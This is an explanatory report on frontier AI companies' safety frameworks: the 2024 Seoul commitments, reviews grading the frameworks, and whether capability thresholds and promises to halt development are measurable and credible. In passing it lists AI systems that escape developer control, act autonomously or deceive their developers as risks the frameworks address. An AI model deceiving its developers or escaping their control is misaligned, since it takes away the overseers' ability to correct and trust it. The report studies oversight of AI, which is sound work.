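# Do frontier AI companies' safety frameworks contain concrete thresholds and credible commitments to halt?

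## What did AI companies promise at the Seoul summit?

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for the ability to cause severe harm, and what it will do if a test finds that ability. These policies address harms on the scale of biological weapons, automated attacks on critical infrastructure, or AI systems that escape their developers' control. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, came up with the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

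By the spring of 2024, these three companies had frameworks and hardly any others did. At the AI Seoul Summit in May, sixteen companies promised to publish one each, and not to build or release a model whose dangers they could not contain. Most of the later argument about the frameworks is over whether anything in them would make a company keep that second promise.

### The text of the commitments

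The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit and announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on its opening day, 21 May. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. It applies to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

Paragraph I commits the companies to assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Paragraph II covers thresholds, the points at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies should explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. Paragraph III covers mitigations, the measures that keep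 risk below the thresholds, such as changing how a model behaves and securing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone with a copy of them can run the model).

Paragraph IV contains the promise to stop. Ordinarily, a company develops and deploys a model further only if it assesses that the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, would stay below its thresholds. The Seoul pledge is a stronger commitment for the extreme case. If mitigations "cannot be applied" to bring a model's risk under the thresholds, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In the UK government's press release for the announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge as a promise to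 halt and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

In the other four paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving their methods and to assign people and money to the work. They also promise to report publicly on how they carry it out, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the process.

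### Who signed, and who published

The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Four more companies joined days before that summit, bringing the total to twenty. The web page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes the additions in an entry dated 7 February 2025 but doesn't name the companies. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

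SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, provides the fullest count of which companies kept the promise to publish a safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found twelve signatories with a framework and named six without one. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has the same twelve and the same six, and also accounts for the two remaining companies.

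| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung Electronics | none |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, which METR does not count as a framework for severe risks. Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

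Some of the twelve companies were late: xAI had only a draft until August 2025, and METR still listed Nvidia as having no framework in an earlier version of its list. The count is also generous because it includes Cohere and Nvidia. The Seoul text calls for a framework "focused on severe risks", but METR noted that these two companies' documents concentrate on risks in particular domains and uses, such as insecure code or unlawful discrimination, as well as or instead of catastrophic risks.

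There is little sign that the six have caught up since. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks and Zhipu, now Z.ai, a D-. Low grades are to be expected for companies with little in writing, but they don't establish whether a framework exists. Mistral and IBM may have unpublished ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists both as signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that use the code to show that they comply with EU law on models posing systemic risk must give the EU's AI Office a framework. Submitting a framework to a regulator without publishing it would not meet the Seoul promise. Two large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments, and Stelling and colleagues found no framework from either.

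### The if-then logic

Nearly all the frameworks use if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays the model until they are. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the idea at length. The account is sympathetic, since its author helped develop the idea in 2023.

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The framework requires that a determined user reliably fail to get such help from the model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. If the company's own testers then find a prompt that still elicits the instructions, the first requirement is not met, so the company does not release the model. If it cannot protect the weights either, then under the Carnegie version it should not even store the model.

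The condition on storage is the one that restricts training. A company that may not hold a dangerous model without adequate security cannot wait until training ends to find out whether it has one, so it has to stop when it sees warning signs. This is why evaluators tend to use tests that are easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails an easy biology test is probably a long way from being able to advise on a weapon, and the company gets some warning if the model passes.

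In 2024, the scheme appealed to people who disagreed about how close dangerous AI capabilities were. If the capabilities were close, safeguards would come soon, and if they were remote, the scheme would require little more than some testing. But its effect depends on how each company words the "if" and the "then".

A *capability threshold* (the "if") is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The *safeguard standard* (the "then") is how well those safeguards must work once a model reaches the threshold. SaferAI calls the measurable versions of these the key risk indicator and the key control indicator. In principle, both follow from the company's *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability of harm of a given severity.

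Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will tolerate a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that its model leads to an attack with more than a thousand deaths. It estimates that a model with a certain level of biological skill, and no safeguards, would raise that chance to 1 in 1,000. The capability threshold therefore belongs well below that level of skill. The safeguard standard is a hundredfold cut in risk, which roughly means defeating 99 of every 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed. The company then compares the remaining risk, called the *residual risk*, with its tolerance. But Bengio and colleagues observed that real frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds of the kind found in aviation or nuclear power.

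*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what already exists, so it depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 without AI, 5 in 10,000 with the models already on the market, and 6 in 10,000 after a new model is released. The increase is 1 in 10,000 measured against the current market and 5 in 10,000 measured against a world without AI. OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical weapons is the tools available in 2021, so it stays the same as the industry advances. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it seems a model could fall below them just because another company's model offers the same help.

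"Stopping", too, can mean different things. A company that halts deployment keeps the model in-house but may continue training it, while one that halts development stops training as well. Under Meta's framework, the company does not release a model at "high" risk and stops developing it at "critical" risk. METR treats the two as separate elements when it compares frameworks, because a company can promise one without the other.

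Withdrawal applies to a model that people are already using. A company can cut off access to a model it runs on its own servers, but not to one whose weights it has published, because other people have copies. The Seoul pledge uses the words "develop" and "deploy" but doesn't mention withdrawing a model. "Not deploy" could be read as covering a model already in use, but the text doesn't require that reading. Some frameworks go further than a pause and provide for deleting a model's weights.

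### What the pledge leaves open

The commitments let each company set its own thresholds, based on factors including model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards and the setting in which people will use the model. They set no minimum, so two companies could define intolerable risk at very different levels and both comply. They also don't define "severe" or specify whether thresholds refer to total or marginal risk, which matters for clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when competitors have done so.

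Companies also judge their own residual risk. Under paragraph IV, they proceed "only if they assess" that the risk will stay below the threshold. Outside evaluators and governments may contribute to the assessment, but the companies don't need their agreement.

The phrase "cannot be applied" is also ambiguous. A safeguard might be technically impossible, possible but two years away, or available now but only by making the model much less useful. In the last two cases, a company could argue that mitigations can be applied, so the extreme case has not arrived. The ordinary rule should still hold the model back in the meantime, but that rule relies on the company's own assessment. The pledge has no deadline, standard of proof or outside arbiter, so it is hard to describe a situation in which a company would have to concede that the pledge applies.

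The commitments also deliberately allow the thresholds to change. The signatories' approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes in public. In the UK government press release, Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, praised the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". There is a good case for this flexibility, because tests for dangerous capabilities were very new and a number fixed in 2024 could easily have turned out to measure the wrong thing. But it also lets a company lower its standard as a model approaches it. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

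The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them. In September 2026, six of the Seoul signatories agreed a further pledge with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described that pledge as keeping the United States on a self-regulatory course.

### When is a threshold concrete, and a promise to halt credible?

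Because the Seoul pledge leaves so much to the companies, its force depends on what they wrote in their frameworks. A note at the end of the commitments gives one standard for judging those frameworks: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The note does not specify who should be able to do this. If only the company can, the threshold is no check on the company, so the natural reading is that outsiders should be able to as well.

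A threshold is concrete if two outsiders with the same evidence would agree on whether a model had crossed it. "Scores above 80% on this named test, with these tools" meets that standard, but "provides meaningful help to a novice" probably doesn't, at least until someone specifies how much help is meaningful and how to measure it. A company can still set a measurable threshold far too high, or tie it to a test that has little to do with real danger, and a vaguer threshold applied by careful people might protect the public better. But outsiders can't check whether a company has followed a vague threshold. This was Stelling and colleagues' main criticism of the frameworks as tools of accountability: the commitments are too loose for an outsider to predict what a company will decide, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word.

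People outside an AI company cannot see its intentions, so they have to judge its commitment to halt by its incentives to keep it. To be credible to them, the commitment needs a measurable threshold and must meet four other conditions. Its trigger must be clear and cover missing safeguards as well as dangerous capabilities. Some person or body must have the authority to stop a launch when the rest of the company wants to go ahead. Outsiders must be able to see a breach, because a secret one would go unpunished. And a breach must have consequences for the company, such as a fine, a lawsuit, lost customers or the departure of staff who took the promise seriously.

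Neither test measures how safely a company behaves. Stelling and colleagues warned that some developers may do more than they are willing to put in their frameworks, while others write firm commitments and do not follow through.

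## Who has reviewed the safety frameworks, and what did they look for?

Several organisations have reviewed the frameworks to see how concrete the thresholds are and how firm the promises are. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the companies on whether they had done what they promised at Seoul. METR sorts and quotes the provisions without judging them. SaferAI scores the wording against a checklist, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) collects letter grades from a panel of experts. The reviews treat thresholds and halt commitments so differently that a framework can do well in one and poorly in another.

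### Checking whether the provisions exist

The Midas Project announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for publishing a framework. The tracker covered the sixteen original signatories. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment.

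Meeting "every component" is a demanding standard, because the Seoul commitments require a good deal more than publishing a document. The ten companies include Meta, which had published a framework that month, so the count combines companies with incomplete frameworks and companies with none. The Midas Project found that the thresholds in every framework, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, were vague and left out some risks. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with covering biological weapons, cybersecurity and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers. Its announcement included no separate result for promises to halt. The grades date from early 2025, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

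METR first published its comparison in August 2024, and the latest edition, from December 2025, covers all twelve published frameworks. It quotes what each company wrote on each of nine common elements, alongside the matching passages of the EU's Code of Practice and of Senate Bill 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish a framework.

METR found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The two groups of nine are not identical. Magic's framework has thresholds but no condition for halting deployment, while Naver's doesn't define capability thresholds but says the company should deploy a system only if its safeguards have proven effective.

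These counts record only whether a company addressed a subject, and the strength of the language varies enormously. Under halting development, METR quotes Microsoft's statement that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. For Google DeepMind, it quotes a passage giving examples of when the company would consider the risk acceptable enough to continue. Both companies count as having the element, so "eight of twelve have conditions for halting development" does not mean that eight companies have firmly promised to stop. This comparison is probably a good place to start for anyone who wants the exact wording.

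### Scoring the wording

SaferAI tries to measure that difference in strength. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies.

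The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions:

- *Risk identification* covers how a company finds possible dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
- *Risk analysis and evaluation* covers risk tolerance, capability thresholds and safeguard standards.
- *Risk treatment* covers the safeguards themselves, and the monitoring that shows whether they still work.
- *Risk governance* covers who decides, who checks the decision and what the company tells the public.

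Within each dimension, the reviewers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

The reviewers score a framework on each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% means that the company does not mention the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, and 25% that it gives some limited information. A score of 50% requires a structured approach but allows important gaps, while 75% allows only minor ones. Comprehensive provisions score 90% and exemplary ones 100%. The steps are smaller at the bottom because the reviewers wanted to distinguish a passing mention from no mention at all.

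Discretionary language such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework should establish, before the danger arrives, what the company will do, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan in time. On some criteria, a company can make up for softer wording by letting outside auditors verify what it does.

The reviewers score capability thresholds described in words separately from those with a number attached. They also score whether the company has a clear policy of pausing development when it cannot meet the required safeguard standard, until it has sufficient controls. No company scored above 50% on this criterion. It belongs to a dimension that also covers risk tolerance, thresholds and safeguard standards, and that dimension makes up a quarter of the total score. Even a perfect promise to stop would therefore make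 up only a small part of a company's overall score, so the overall score doesn't measure whether the company would stop.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

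The low scores partly reflect a deliberately strict benchmark. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and point out that other high-risk industries had decades to develop such practices. To see how much better a company could do using only existing provisions, they calculated a *peer ceiling* by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combining those scores with the usual weights. A company that copied the best provision for every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. This helps answer the complaint that the benchmark's standards are impossible to meet, since each of these provisions already appears in some company's framework. It is weaker evidence that one company could adopt them all, because a promise that requires little sacrifice from a company well behind the frontier might require a great deal from a leader.

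The 51% is probably too low. It is the average of the ceilings for the four dimensions, and the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is 28%, the same as OpenAI's score there. By the reviewers' definition, the two figures could match only if no company outscored OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension. But on one of those criteria, how clearly a company describes the security its models need, G42 scored 90% and OpenAI 10%. The gap between ordinary practice and the best existing provisions is therefore probably larger than the published figures suggest.

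Stelling and colleagues rescored companies that revised their frameworks during the assessment, but Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. Its 34% score is therefore for version 2.2, from May 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported an earlier round of SaferAI ratings, published in July 2025 and also based on 65 criteria. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

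### Asking a panel of experts

Safety frameworks are one of six domains in which the Index's July 2026 edition grades nine companies. Others include current harms and information sharing. Seven academics and policy experts sat on the panel, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. They used public evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

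For the frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators, and SaferAI supplied its underlying evidence. The panel did all the grading. Each reviewer gave a company one letter for the whole domain, with no fixed weights, and the Index averaged the letters. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and the individual grades are confidential. Thresholds and halt commitments come up often in the reviewers' comments, but they are not graded separately, so readers cannot tell how much a weak halt commitment lowered a company's grade.

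Five of the nine companies have published frameworks. The table lists their July grades alongside SaferAI's scores and the grades from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Overall score, Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks grade, December 2025, Future of Life Institute | Frameworks grade, July 2026, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
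| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The other four companies had no framework to grade. DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. A D- is one step below the grade for xAI, which has a framework.

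Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though the company had weakened its promise to pause and members of the panel had sharply criticised the change. Reviewers also called the new framework the most detailed of the group and liked its provisions for outside review. Because one letter covers everything, detail and oversight can outweigh a weaker commitment to halt. Someone who cares mainly about whether companies would stop could reasonably have lowered the grade.

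There is no later edition yet: in December 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still featuring the summer Index on its website.

### Why the rankings differ

SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind, but few other reviewers rank Meta higher. AI Lab Watch, a site where the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman rates companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. The July 2026 Index gave Google DeepMind an overall score of 2.01, about a C, and Meta 1.32, about a D+.

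The reviewers disagree mostly because they counted different things. SaferAI looked only at the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch and the Index also considered things like published safety research and model cards (the reports that companies issue with a new model, describing how they tested it). In the frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found that Meta made more explicit commitments than Google DeepMind on working out how its models could cause a catastrophe and on monitoring them after release. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which the scoring rules penalise. Because the scores measure different things, it is a coincidence that Google DeepMind received 20% from both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch.

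In the Index's frameworks domain, the panel used SaferAI's own indicators and much of its material, so different evidence explains less of the gap between their rankings there. The panel still graded Google DeepMind a full letter above Meta in December 2025, though by July 2026 the lead had shrunk to one notch, C against C-. Newer versions of the frameworks may explain some of the difference from SaferAI's ranking. The rest presumably comes from judgment, because each panellist could decide what mattered most.

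Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to mean much. With 65 criteria, raising the score on one criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to a company's total, so three such changes in Google DeepMind's favour would have reversed the order. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether a criterion is "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%) addressed. The order also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Meta was ahead by six points on risk analysis and evaluation, four on governance and one on risk identification, while Google DeepMind was ahead by seven on risk treatment. If risk treatment made up half of the total and the other three dimensions split the rest equally, Google DeepMind would lead by nearly two points.

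SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also drew on model cards and research papers, but it later dropped these sources for three reasons. A model card may record something the company did only once, whereas a framework is a commitment about the future. Large companies also publish more, which could inflate their scores, and model cards vary in depth even within one company. These are good reasons, but scoring only the frameworks misses some broken promises. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues mention the episode as a limitation of their approach, since they score promises whether or not companies keep them.

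Reviewers who add public evidence can catch failures of that kind, but they still can't see what happens inside a company. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a low score is careless or writes little down.

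## Do the frameworks define measurable thresholds for dangerous capabilities?

The frameworks mostly do not define measurable thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Most describe in words the abilities that would worry the company, and a few put numbers on the harm those abilities could cause. They rarely quantify the abilities themselves, and very few published thresholds are concrete enough for outsiders to apply. The most specific thresholds concern AI systems that speed up AI research, but even for these, the companies have had trouble deciding what to measure.

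### How much risk is too much

In principle, companies derive capability thresholds from a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues looked for tolerances that combined the severity of a harm with its probability, and found none in the 12 companies' frameworks. Meta scored highest for defining any risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%. No company documented a process for setting a tolerance, such as consulting outside experts or the public.

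The companies did better at describing the outcomes they want to avoid. Meta scored 75% on that criterion because it lists catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. xAI set its threshold at more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It did not specify a tolerance for losing control of a model. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Meta and xAI had updated their frameworks, so their current wording may differ.

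In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The financial figure is at least a hundred times xAI's. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI says it set the higher threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

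These figures describe how severe a harm would be, but not how likely it would have to be for the company to hold back a model. For example, xAI's figure of a hundred deaths does not show whether the company would release a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing them, or only one with a 1 in a million chance. OpenAI comes closest to specifying this in its newer document. It says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers both when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, but it sets no maximum for the risk it will accept.

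### From harms to capabilities

Companies can't test a new model directly for a harm such as a hundred deaths, so they need capability thresholds, which translate the harm into something the model can do. For thresholds described in words, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest in SaferAI's ratings, at 50% each, because they had tiers that triggered different responses. OpenAI has two tiers. When it revised its framework, it explained that a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented ones.

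Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or below for setting numerical thresholds. Stelling and colleagues give "meaningful uplift" as the typical phrase. Uplift is how much the model improves what people can do, and the companies that use the phrase rarely specify how much uplift is meaningful.

The July 2026 Index made the criticism more mildly, saying that the frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", but its recommendations were stronger. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It criticized xAI for having no procedure that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment, and without such a procedure a precise number would achieve little.

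The current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show where the frameworks are imprecise. The table compares OpenAI's new document with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which was still in force in early December 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1.

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
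| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No baseline given |
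| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | "Uplift in reference scenarios" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

All three companies are fairly clear about whom a model would have to help, but vague about how much. Google DeepMind's "expected harm" has the right form for a measurable threshold, since in statistics expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, but the threshold contains no figure for either. Its reference scenarios might clarify the meaning, but the threshold doesn't describe them.

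Thresholds written in words can be more specific than this. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for *novel* chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom it would otherwise have to recruit. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that the specialists number in the hundreds, that the weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and that "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Two experts could still disagree about whether a particular model crosses the threshold, but they would be applying the same criterion. The policy doesn't name a test that would settle their disagreement. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a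 model has passed a threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use some numbers that they leave out of their published threshold definitions. OpenAI's evaluations have "pre-determined" levels of performance that indicate a model may have reached a new tier, and Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that prompt a closer look. Low scores for quantification therefore partly reflect what outsiders can check. Publishing these levels would still not fully define the thresholds, because both companies combine test results with expert assessment, and OpenAI calls its final determination a "holistic judgment".

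A threshold for a model's abilities also works only while the rest of the world stays roughly the same. If equipment gets cheaper or attackers get better at drawing out a model's abilities, the same model becomes more dangerous. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or below on monitoring such changes.

### Turning "meaningful uplift" into a test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants to know whether its model gives novices meaningful uplift. It recruits people with a basic science degree and gives them a harmless laboratory task that requires many of the same skills as making a biological weapon. Half of them, chosen at random, can use only the internet. The other half can also use the model, with its refusals switched off so that the trial measures what it is able to do. The success rate is 10% without the model and 25% with it.

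Is a gap of 15 percentage points meaningful? That depends first on how many people took part. With 20 in each group, the result is 5 successes against 2, which could easily be luck. Statisticians express this with a 95% interval, a range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. It is approximately the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and for *n* people in each group the standard error is

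√(0.10 × 0.90 / *n* + 0.25 × 0.75 / *n*).

For *n* = 20, the interval runs from about −8 to 38 points, so the model might make no difference or might more than quadruple the success rate. For *n* = 200 and the same percentages, the interval narrows to about 8 to 22 points.

The verdict also depends on the rule. Here are four that a company could reasonably adopt:

| The model crosses the threshold if... | 20 people per group | 200 people per group |
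|---|---|---|
| the whole interval is above zero | Not crossed | Crossed |
| the measured gap is at least 10 points | Crossed | Crossed |
| the measured gap is at least 20 points | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| the interval includes a gap of 25 points or more | Crossed | Not crossed |

A company that chose its rule after seeing the results could get either verdict from either trial. The larger trial also changes two of the verdicts, in opposite directions. If the company must act only when a trial demonstrates uplift, a small trial is in its commercial interest, because it is unlikely to demonstrate any. If the company must act unless the trial rules out a large uplift, it has a reason to pay for a big trial. Assuming the true success rates are 10% and 25%, a trial would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing the gap from zero.

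The baseline matters just as much. If the people without the model could use other current chatbots, perhaps 20% of them would succeed, and the gap would shrink to 5 points. OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI both exclude those chatbots. Even a perfect trial would measure success at a substitute task. Estimating expected deaths from that result requires further assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack and what else would stop them.

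A vague threshold can still be useful, because a company can decide in advance to treat doubtful cases as crossings. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with a model called Astra. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity includes a model that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The threshold doesn't specify how many systems are "many", or how hardened they must be. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, and that it was tightening its security controls accordingly. But outsiders can't check the opposite case, in which a company looks at similar evidence and concludes that its model falls short.

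### Measuring the speed of AI research

Automated AI research should be easier to quantify, because the worry is about speed. If AI systems did much of the work of improving AI, every other dangerous capability could arrive before anyone had prepared for it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for automated AI research, defined at least partly by comparing the pace of progress with an earlier pace.

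Stelling and colleagues single out OpenAI's version because it uses numbers. A model reaches the threshold if it brings about "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so "sustainably for several months". Checking this would require dating two models, deciding that the difference between them amounts to a generation, and comparing the interval with 2024. If the equivalent step took ten months then (an invented figure), the threshold is two months. Judging whether two steps are equivalent requires a common scale for models several generations apart, and outsiders see only when OpenAI releases models, not when it finishes them. The measurement would also come late, because at one generation every two months, two or more generations could pass before the pace had lasted "several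 months".

Anthropic's threshold has changed repeatedly in 2026. Version 3.0, in February, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic acknowledged the ambiguity in April. Anthropic meant the rate at which capabilities improve, which doesn't necessarily double when research effort does.

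Version 3.4 gives an example. In a normal year, computing power for training might triple and algorithms might become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the effective scaleup for that year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

That definition is about as clear as any in the frameworks, but the rest of the threshold is harder to apply. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling and compare it with two baselines, the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without them. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend would bring still greater acceleration. The first baseline is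 a counterfactual, so it cannot be measured directly.

In the July revision, Anthropic also settled a case that people had raised in discussion, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools bring it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because a steady trend doesn't indicate a runaway one. This reasoning is sensible, but it narrows the threshold. Anthropic admits in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

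Google DeepMind has removed the number from its description of accelerating AI progress. Version 2.0 of its framework referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Since version 3.0, the wording has been "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An assessor always had to choose a measure of progress, but must now also choose the historical period and decide how much faster is "substantially". A model must also have "been used" to achieve the acceleration, so it can meet the condition only after that has happened.

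Suppose automation triples a company's pace of progress. The company would cross Anthropic's threshold if the other conditions hold, and it would exceed the example in Google DeepMind's old definition, but it would fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. People would disagree about whether it meets Google DeepMind's current definition.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have a second way to reach the threshold, full automation of research work. Anthropic's policy refers to replacing all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, and Google DeepMind's to automating "any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. A company could test this more directly, by giving the model a team's work and seeing whether it can do it. But "any team" could mean every team or just one, which would require very different levels of ability.

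In the autumn of 2026, METR assessed Anthropic against its threshold, with unusual access that included a private version of the company's August risk report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the pace of progress, and AP (2026) reported its finding as development about twice as fast as a year earlier. That sounds like the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but the threshold uses a different baseline, which is progress that owed little to AI.

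Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing to investors in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the documentation is about a single model and the declaration is about where the research is heading.

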